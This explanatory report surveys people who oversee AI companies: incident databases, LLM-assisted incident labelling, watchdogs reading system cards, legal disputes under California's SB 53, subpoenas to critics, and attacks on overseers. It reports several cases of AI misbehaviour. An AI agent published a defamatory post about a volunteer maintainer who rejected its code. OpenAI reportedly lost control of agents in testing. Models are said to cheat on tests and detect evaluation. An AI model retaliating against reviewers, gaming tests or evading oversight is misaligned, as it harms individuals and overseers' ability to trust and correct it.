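The OECD's monitor has an advantage in coverage. Its recent entries include scams in Serbia and Turkey and a dispute over disability reviews in Bulgaria, whereas Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their AI Incident Database probably has too many cases from wealthy countries and English-language media. If their database stopped, the monitor would still pick up many new events, but users would have to do much of the sorting themselves.

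MIT's AI Incident Tracker could not replace the AI Incident Database, because it has no incidents of its own. It labels 1,600 incidents from the database, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* credits the database's team with reviewing the reports and ensuring their quality. But ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, refers in *Avoiding AI Pitfalls in 2026* to the "MIT AI Incident Database", as though MIT had collected the cases.

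Other databases cover only one kind of incident. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which people relied on material that AI had made up, such as citations to nonexistent cases. The AI Incident Database also covers these errors once they reach a court or affect a client. Paeth and colleagues see a role for specialized databases because popular AI systems can repeat the same failure many times, and experts in a field can sort its cases better. If Charlotin stopped, another lawyer could search the same public court records, but would have to keep doing so as new cases appeared.

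| Record | Who or what selects the entries | Main source | Could it grow without the AI Incident Database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors | News reports | – |
| AIAAIC | Editors | News reports | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Software | News reports | Yes |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's editors | AI Incident Database | No, unless it found another source |
| Charlotin's database | Charlotin | Court cases | Yes |

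The databases that rely on news reports also miss many of the same events. A failure that a company keeps to itself may never reach any of them. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would keep their own records and share them, but eight years later this has mostly not happened. He argues that companies fear creating evidence for lawsuits, since a plaintiff's lawyer would want a detailed account of how a product hurt someone. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn lessons from incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the legal risk. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders learn what had gone wrong.

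### Can language models do the editing?

Researchers have automated labelling more than any other part of the work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the MIT tracker, in which a language model summarized and labelled each incident, then rated the harm in a separate step. Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

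The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a better test, a pilot study in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, using only the original reports. They labelled each incident's severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower type of risk. The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight language models.

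For severity and the EU risk level, the researchers used a score called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared gap between two ratings, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Before their discussion, the two reviewers scored only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level.

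Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. They did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero, which means they agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every set of labels. It was also the most consistent model. When it repeated a task, it gave the same label 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

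These results are promising but probably overstate how well the models perform. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they used for the final scores, so the clarifications may work less well on new cases. They plan to set aside other incidents for later checks. Three of the five sets of labels also had only one rating per incident, so a single changed answer moved the share of matching labels by ten percentage points.

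The comparison with humans was also uneven. The baseline measures how well the reviewers agreed with each other before their discussion, but the models had to match the labels the reviewers chose afterwards. If the reviewers first agreed on seven of ten incidents and each won half the arguments about the other three, each would match the final labels on 8.5 incidents on average. A model that matched seven would reach the human baseline but do worse than either reviewer.

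Even a perfect result would cover only labelling, because the AI Incident Database's editors had already decided that the ten events were incidents and grouped the reports about each one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) addresses the grouping with a method for finding existing incidents related to a new report. This could save an editor a lot of searching, but someone would still have to decide whether two similar crashes were the same crash.

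Deciding what counts as an incident may be the hardest part to automate, as the OECD's broad and sometimes contradictory entries suggest. A useful test would be to give models several months of submissions to the AI Incident Database and compare their decisions with the editors'. The test would need to include submissions the editors rejected, because accepted submissions alone can't show whether a model would reject the right ones.

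## Who reads what the companies publish and holds them to it?

AI companies publish a great deal about their models, but few people have time to read it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 was 150 pages long, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The card for Opus 4.7, published five months later, was 232 pages long, according to the blogger plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. At two minutes a page, the later card would take nearly eight hours to read.

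Safety frameworks matter because they contain the companies' promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and that four more joined later. Twelve companies had published theirs when METR wrote the paper. Nothing happens automatically when a company breaks such a promise. Somebody has to compare the framework with what the company did, and then get other people to care.

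Companies also change their promises. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 it said it might release one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

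A system card can change after publication. Anthropic revised one to describe a new version of a safeguard, and attached a list of changes detailed enough to include the deletion of the word "further". The list is helpful, but anyone who had read only the first version would still have the wrong idea of how the safeguard worked.

### Writers, watchdogs and reporters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase (also called thezvi), reviews system cards at length soon after they come out. His review of the Claude Fable 5.1 card reduced more than 200 pages to about 4,500 words. He explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that he concentrated on what had changed since the last cards because Anthropic now publishes so many of them. He also looks for the reasons behind results. In July, he noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the model was less capable at cyberattacks than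 its general ability would suggest, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on relevant material.

Watchdog groups summarize what companies publish and also make accusations against them. The Midas Project started in 2024 with one full-time employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. In a fundraising appeal that year, it reported that it had spent less than $25,000 and relied on volunteers. It had already built a website that monitored changes to companies' safety policies. By September 2026 it had at least one other senior staff member. Encode, a nonprofit that helped draft California's AI safety law, had three staff in 2025, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well the companies' policies manage risk.

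Specialist reporters have editors and can ask a company for an answer. Some newsletters also question companies. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". After Google updated its reasoning system Deep Think, the newsletter Model Republic asked where the evaluations were. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied. When the newsletter asked again, Google added that it had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

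That conclusion is an inference, and Google may have had the tests it described. But if no one had asked the first question, the release a week later would have looked normal.

### Grading nine companies at once

Most of these readers examine one company or one document at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compares companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and an optional company survey. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

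Small differences between the grades don't mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the score is a plain average of seven reviewers' grades in six areas, one reviewer raising one of those 42 grades by a full letter would have kept OpenAI at a C+. The gap between Anthropic (2.66) and Mistral (0.33) is much too large to explain that way.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without making any model safer. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Still, publishing more is useful in itself. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for the December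 2025 edition. The prospect of a bad grade presumably encouraged them, though they may have had other reasons.

The index also shows trends that are hard to see in a single document. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came near certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

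The index could probably continue if any one reviewer left, since six others grade the same companies from the same evidence. The institute, which collects that evidence, would be harder to replace.

### Did OpenAI break California's safety law?

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework mostly risked embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has banned misleading statements about whether they do. According to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*, the full requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

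In February, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and Midas argued that the company's framework therefore required special safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

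According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and clarified it in the system card released with the model. Because it explained the rule on the day it relied on the explanation, OpenAI will have trouble convincing anyone who suspects that it broke the rule. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read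 the documents and saw no ambiguity, but Encode helped write the law and is not a neutral judge.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. The release may therefore have been less dangerous than the label suggests, but that doesn't answer the legal question if the label alone triggered the safeguard requirement. Johnston's best point was that SB 53 requires very little. A company can choose its own plan and change it whenever it likes, so OpenAI could have rewritten the unclear passage before the release.

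Midas made a second set of allegations in September. They concerned another OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, in which the company promises to rate every new model from one to three in four categories of risk. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report in Fortune, Midas found that OpenAI had published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

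OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explains how its practices fit the regulations. Midas replied that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories. Astra's documentation discusses whether people can control the model and describes live monitoring for misbehavior, but gives no rating.

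Anyone can check whether the published documents include the ratings, but it is harder to know whether OpenAI assigned them privately and whether that would satisfy the law. Midas's complaint is a strong criticism of OpenAI's openness, since outsiders can't tell which safeguards the framework required for Astra. Its strength as a legal claim depends on exactly what OpenAI promised to do with the ratings.

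### What the state did

California's attorney general enforces SB 53. In February his office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Its public actions since then have centered on the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the department was demanding more information from OpenAI about that attack and other security incidents, and mentioned it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

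California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

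The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the case may never settle what SB 53 required of OpenAI in February or September. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and the lawsuit is not evidence that Midas was right.

The lawsuit overlaps with Midas's criticism in one respect, because it accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety. But the state had information that readers of system cards did not. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

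The state may still need outside readers to tell it where to look. The lawyers Hirst and Hossain describe the attorney general's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Even with them, his office would have many laws to enforce and many companies to watch, whereas Midas can spend a week on one system card.

### Documents the companies never meant to publish

Reporters can sometimes obtain what a company hasn't published, even though they have no legal power to demand it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Within days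 of her first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would release most of them from the promise.

Piper could not have found this by reading OpenAI's public documents. She needed former employees who trusted her with papers they could lose a great deal of money for sharing, and an employer willing to publish them. The agreements had also kept other potential critics quiet, so her story made it safer for more people to speak.

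Afterwards, Mowshowitz analyzed the fallout, including the agreements, in *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about that month's resignations of safety staff. Many people can do this kind of analysis once the documents are public.

The episode seems to have had a lasting effect inside OpenAI. More than a year later, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, recalled the crisis when he publicly criticized the company's subpoenas to Midas and Encode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He warned OpenAI not to lose the public's trust again.

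### Has AI Lab Watch stopped?

AI Lab Watch tracked the safety practices of the leading companies, and one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, did most of the work. Reporters were still using it as a source in autumn 2025. Drew cited it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, an article about how xAI released a model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the safety policy the company had published in August.

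It is unclear whether the project has stopped since then and, if so, why. A website can stay online for years after its author stops updating it, and a reader who sees no new criticism of a company may conclude that the company has behaved well, even though nobody has checked.

No single organization has clearly taken AI Lab Watch's place, but others do much of the same work. Model Republic has compared Google's and xAI's releases with their policies, Midas has done the same for OpenAI, and the AI Safety Index grades all of them. The index comes out only every six months, so a company could release several models between editions. An independent writer who checks each release can report problems while the model is still new. If AI Lab Watch has stopped, the main effect is probably that less prominent companies are checked less regularly, since plenty of people read what OpenAI and Anthropic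 publish.

### Can campaigners be fair monitors?

Companies have good reason to ask who is judging them. The Midas Project says it monitors technology companies, but also that it counters "corporate propaganda" and advocates responsible development. Johnston previously worked for animal welfare groups, and *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, covers how he applies that movement's watchdog tactics to AI companies. The institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it says openly that its index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Encode's president is one of the index's seven reviewers.

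A campaigner may stop reading a document after finding grounds for a good accusation, but the accusation can still be true. Readers can check Midas's claim about the missing ratings without trusting Midas, because both of the documents it compares are public. The grades in the index are harder to check because they depend on the reviewers' judgment, so the reviewers' other commitments matter more. It helps that the institute publishes the reviewers' names, their reasons and the evidence they used.

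Accurate criticism can still mislead people if critics single out some companies. Midas's allegations under SB 53 in February and September all concerned OpenAI. The index ranks OpenAI second of nine, but someone who read only the allegations could think it was the worst offender. Companies that publish detailed promises also give critics more to check than companies that publish vague ones. The best remedy is to apply the same questions to every company, as the index does, though seven volunteers can't examine each release as closely as Midas examined GPT-5.3-Codex.

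The lack of editors is a more practical worry. Mowshowitz publishes on his own site, and nobody has to approve a post before thousands of people read it. Editors don't prevent every mistake. Fortune revised its February article on the day it appeared, though it told readers about the changes. It moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make the dispute clear and clarified what OpenAI had called ambiguous. A reporter who takes up a watchdog's claim also does some of an editor's work, as Fortune's did by setting out OpenAI's argument about autonomy beside Midas's accusation.

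In its 2024 appeal, Midas admitted that it had no strong record of changing companies' behavior and that its campaigns might put AI company staff off safety altogether. Johnston thought companies would take the threat to their reputation seriously only once such campaigns reached a certain size. SB 53 may have lowered that threshold, because even a tiny group can now point a prosecutor to a possible violation.

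### Could a language model do the reading?

Language models can read 232 pages in minutes, and people already use them as guides to these documents. Mowshowitz advises readers confused by something in his review to ask one of the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. A model given both of OpenAI's frameworks and Astra's system card could very likely tell whether the card includes a rating for loss of control.

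Software can also watch for changes, but most changes are trivial. In September 2026 the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI had replaced a link on the web page for its Frontier Governance Framework. The old link led to an article about the Hugging Face attack, and the new one led to a safety overview of Astra. A language model could probably discard most updates like this one, but an important change may be just as short, such as a few added words that limit when a safeguard applies.

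Using a company's own model to read the company's documents also creates a conflict of interest. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced the same problem when they relied on OpenAI's model. The problem is fairly easy to remedy for system cards because they are public, so a reader can put the same questions to models from several companies and then check the quoted passages by hand.

Models are much less likely to replace people in the work beyond reading documents. Former OpenAI employees gave Piper their documents because they trusted her to protect them. Google's press office answered Model Republic's questions, and the answers became part of the evidence. Midas signed an accusation against a company that can afford far more lawyers, and Midas could be called on to defend what it wrote. A model can draft such an accusation in a minute, but the company has little reason to reply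 if nobody is willing to sign it.

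## How do such people stop doing the work?

People who check AI companies can stop for ordinary reasons, such as a better job, a grant that runs out or exhaustion. They can also lose access to the models they test, or come under pressure from lawyers, public attacks or hackers. Recent cases of legal pressure, a public attack and hacking are well documented, and the targets carried on in all of them. But people who quietly give up are less likely to write about it, so these cases don't show that such pressure usually fails.

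### Job offers and exhaustion

AI companies and evaluators need people with the same skills, and the companies can offer shares as well as a salary. That gives an evaluator's staff a reason to move, but it is harder to count how many have. Some people move from AI companies to evaluators, but METR's trouble with hiring suggests that job offers from AI companies are among the most common reasons evaluators lose experienced staff.

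Someone who joins an AI company may keep working on safety, with better access. But the public loses an independent source, because the new employer has a say in what that person can publish. Someone who leaves an evaluator for a job elsewhere may still be an independent source. Lawrence Chan had already left METR when he warned, in an interview with Axios, that models increasingly cheat in tests and can learn to recognize when someone is testing them.

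Exhaustion is harder to identify, since people often have several reasons for stopping and don't have to make any of them public. For example, if AI Lab Watch has stopped, the reason is unclear. The risk of exhaustion is probably highest where people do the work unpaid or on top of another job, as both editors of the AI Incident Database do.

People who leave because of a job offer or exhaustion usually leave one at a time. In an evaluation organization with thirty staff, colleagues can often cover for someone who leaves, at least for a while, but a project run by one person stops when that person leaves.

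### Shared money and shared access

A funder that changes its priorities can cause much wider losses, since several organizations may depend on it. Money can also run short without any funder leaving. Axios reports that security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive because larger tests need more computing power. The AI Incident Database had a milder version of this problem when its traffic outgrew its free hosting, but it found a sponsor.

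Small shortages of this kind are probably common, and closures less common. METR, Encode, The Midas Project and the AI Incident Database have all kept going. But METR has plenty of money, so its survival is weak evidence of what would happen to smaller groups if a major funder left the field.

Companies can also take away access, as Midjourney and OpenAI did when they suspended accounts. Invited evaluators seem more likely to get less testing time than to lose access altogether, like the testers who got days with a new model instead of weeks. Shortening the testing time attracts less attention than a ban and can harm the evaluators' work nearly as much, whether or not the company intends it.

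One company's decision can affect every evaluator it has invited, but those evaluators can still test other companies' models. Losing a main funder affects all of an evaluator's work.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from some of its critics. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In an American lawsuit, either side can serve a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on people outside the case.

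By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All seven had criticized OpenAI, according to *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025). OpenAI also subpoenaed some of their leaders personally, including Tyler Johnston of Midas, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

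Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of nine requests to Encode, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a post very hostile to OpenAI. Six of the requests concerned links with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further:

- the names of all Encode's funders, with the amounts and dates of their gifts
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure
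- all documents and communications about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was then trying to get passed

The subpoena to Midas also asked the group to identify all its funders and hand over everything it had about OpenAI's governance, though it didn't mention SB 53. Johnston argued that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom Midas had discussed the company's restructuring. Midas had co-published The OpenAI Files, a report that drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Full compliance could have identified them to the company they had criticized.

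### Was OpenAI looking for Musk's money?

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether a competitor was involved. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon considered a subpoena a routine consequence of joining a legal fight. The other groups had campaigned against the restructuring, and he thought their campaigning raised similar questions. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the critics of dodging questions about their funding, according to The Decoder.

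This is a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, but a weaker one to ask Midas, which Johnston says had no involvement in the lawsuit. Both men replied that they had no funding from Musk, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

The broader requests are much harder to justify. Encode's private messages about a safety law might have revealed its lobbying strategy, but most would have had nothing to do with Musk. Field reports that OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

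Kwon defended the wording by saying that lawyers usually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Even if so, a group with one employee has to find someone to negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that this approach might suit a fight between giant companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

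### What the subpoenas cost

Encode had three staff and found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Midas had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a legal bill of $20,000 would have used more than a quarter of its annual income.

Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers have an ordinary commercial motive to avoid clients already in a dispute, but a watchdog without insurance has more to lose from its next accusation, even if the accusation is true.

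A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. Kwon replied that deputies often do such work part-time and that, according to OpenAI's law firm, someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. According to Landymore, Johnston later said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company knew where he lived.

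OpenAI got little of what it asked for. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Johnston's lawyer told him he didn't have to produce everything. In August, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's demands, a judge had already begun to reconsider how much evidence the company could seek. By mid-October, Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence was over and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

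The critics kept working. SB 53 became law, and Midas accused OpenAI of breaking it in February 2026 and again in September. Nobody can easily measure whether former employees became less willing to talk to Midas, or whether other small groups decided to criticize a different company.

Legal demands on this scale are probably rare, because OpenAI needed an existing lawsuit to make them. They also clearly show how one event can affect many organizations at once. The lawsuit was the root cause, and the coupling factor was that all seven groups had publicly criticized the same company, so having separate funders and staff did not protect them.

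### An AI agent's article about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because an AI agent had written it. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected change (Willison 2026). The case involved no company or lawsuit.

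Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every code contribution, partly to reduce the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also set this task aside for a beginner to learn from. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

He wasn't overseeing an AI company, but he had given an unwelcome verdict on an AI's work under his own name, much as evaluators, benchmark writers and people who read system cards do.

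The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. By this account, the operator supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words, some of which told it to answer people without asking first. The operator apologized, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for those six days.

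Nobody has been able to verify this version of events. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that stretch. Software was therefore very likely doing the posting. The activity is weaker evidence about who had the idea, since the operator could have sent an instruction at any time.

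The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contains no elaborate trick to get around a model's safeguards, so if it is genuine, other people could produce similar behavior by accident.

### How Shambaugh answered

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read the agent's article directly but not his reply or the original discussion. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that the article persuaded some readers.

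Then the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the dispute, attributing quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site admitted that AI had made them up and withdrew the story, and the reporter apologized. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect, neither of which was true of the agent.

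Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing his own version of events so that people who looked up the story would find it. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The agent then became inactive on GitHub. The AI Incident Database recorded the case.

He was unusually well prepared. He already knew how such agents worked, so he realized that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had also limited his personal information online, and he had the time and skill to write a reply. He concluded that the reply had worked "for now", but that the next thousand targets wouldn't be ready.

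### Why one person is more exposed

If the same article had attacked an employee of a large institution, a lawyer could have judged whether it was defamatory, a press officer could have spoken to reporters, and colleagues could have kept the employee's projects going. A volunteer has to do all of this alone, usually in time they would otherwise spend on oversight.

An institution has a reputation that doesn't depend on any one employee, but when a critic works alone, an attack on the critic is an attack on the whole project, because readers have nobody else to trust. The accusation can also harm the critic's life outside AI, since an employer or landlord may search for the critic's name and find it first. False claims take much less effort to make than to check, and AI agents have made them even easier to produce.

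The case doesn't yet show that such attacks drive overseers out. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, in the May–June 2026 issue of Actuarial Review, still describes Shambaugh as a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib. The agent wrote an apology and attacked nobody else. But the fact that one well-prepared person coped is weak evidence that others would.

Attacks like this seem rare so far, and Shambaugh called the one on him the first of its kind. He also warned that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. If he is right, such attacks could hit many independent critics in the same week.

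### Two attacks on METR's systems

Evaluators attract thieves because they have access to valuable models and AI companies' secrets. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year and found no evidence that anyone had obtained sensitive information in either.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in an app written largely by AI left the server open to the internet for several days, and someone stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 in credits. A model developer had given METR those credits for free, so METR didn't lose that much money.

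METR took so long to notice partly because its normal work also uses enormous amounts of computing. Because the credits were free, METR didn't see a growing bill either. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR shut down nearly all its public services and staff access to sensitive data while it investigated. An attack can therefore interrupt an evaluator's work even if the attackers get nothing.

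During the same period, an independent security researcher found a more worrying flaw. METR had mistakenly made unpublished data, including some from private models, accessible to outsiders. The researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

METR called both incidents near-misses. It hired a security lead, bought more help from outside consultants and planned to add a full-time security engineer. Those are sensible steps for an organization that can afford them. But someone working alone to test models would have to pay personally for any protection, and might also have to pay for usage that a thief ran up.

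Two incidents within about three months suggest that evaluators should expect such attacks regularly, though METR may be a more attractive target than most. Neither incident seems to have been an attempt to stop METR's work. The hackers in May probably wanted something to use or sell, and whoever took the key in March used it to run models.

A serious leak could cause a much wider loss of access than either attack did. METR holds confidential information from several AI companies. If any of it leaked, all of them might restrict METR's access, and they might also become warier of other evaluators. The 2026 incidents don't seem to have had that effect, at least at Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data later that year.

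## What happens when a few overseers are lost?

Nobody appears to have measured what happens to AI oversight when the people who do it leave. The field is young, and some possible losses, such as AI Lab Watch, are hard to confirm. But researchers in other fields have studied what happened when software projects lost their developers, companies lost the analysts and newspapers that watched them, and scientists lost leading colleagues. Their figures don't apply directly to AI, but they give some idea of how often other people step in and whether companies behave worse in the meantime.

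### Software projects that lost all their main developers

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The researchers used the truck-factor procedure to identify each project's main developers. They counted a developer as gone if that person's last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers left at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that someone new did enough of the work to become a main developer.

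Of the projects that recovered, 86% did so because a single new main developer took over. Recovery also tended to happen quickly, with 64% of recoveries in the first year and 23% in the second. By this count, fewer than one in ten of the projects still without a successor after two years found one later, though some hadn't had much time to do so.

The 41% could be too high or too low. Some developers who seemed to have left had probably only taken a break. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of returning. The 1,932 projects were all popular, though, and the researchers excluded any that described themselves as unmaintained. Both choices probably raised the recovery rate, so an obscure project might do worse.

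Having more main developers didn't always help. The Point Cloud Library, a software project with a truck factor of six, lost all six of its main developers. Five made their last change before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. A nonprofit that had supported the project financially had not updated its website or social media accounts since 2014. The researchers don't establish why the developers left, but the timing would fit a common-cause failure.

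Some AI oversight could recover in the same way as these projects. For example, a stranger could take over Spiral-Bench without asking anyone, but couldn't take over METR's access to Anthropic's internal data that way. A delay in recovering would also do more harm in AI oversight than in much of software. People can often keep using an old program for a year after its developers leave, but an evaluator's results go out of date much faster.

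### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

A successor who appears quickly can be a risk. xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, depended for years on one unpaid maintainer. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. The following year, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. He replied that it was an unpaid hobby project, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility.

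In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of xz containing a backdoor that could have let an attacker into a huge number of computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't responsible for checking xz, noticed that logins on a test machine had slowed slightly. He investigated and published a warning in March. The backdoor had mostly reached test editions of Linux, so the damage was limited. The original maintainer took back control and released a clean version about two months later. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the attack.

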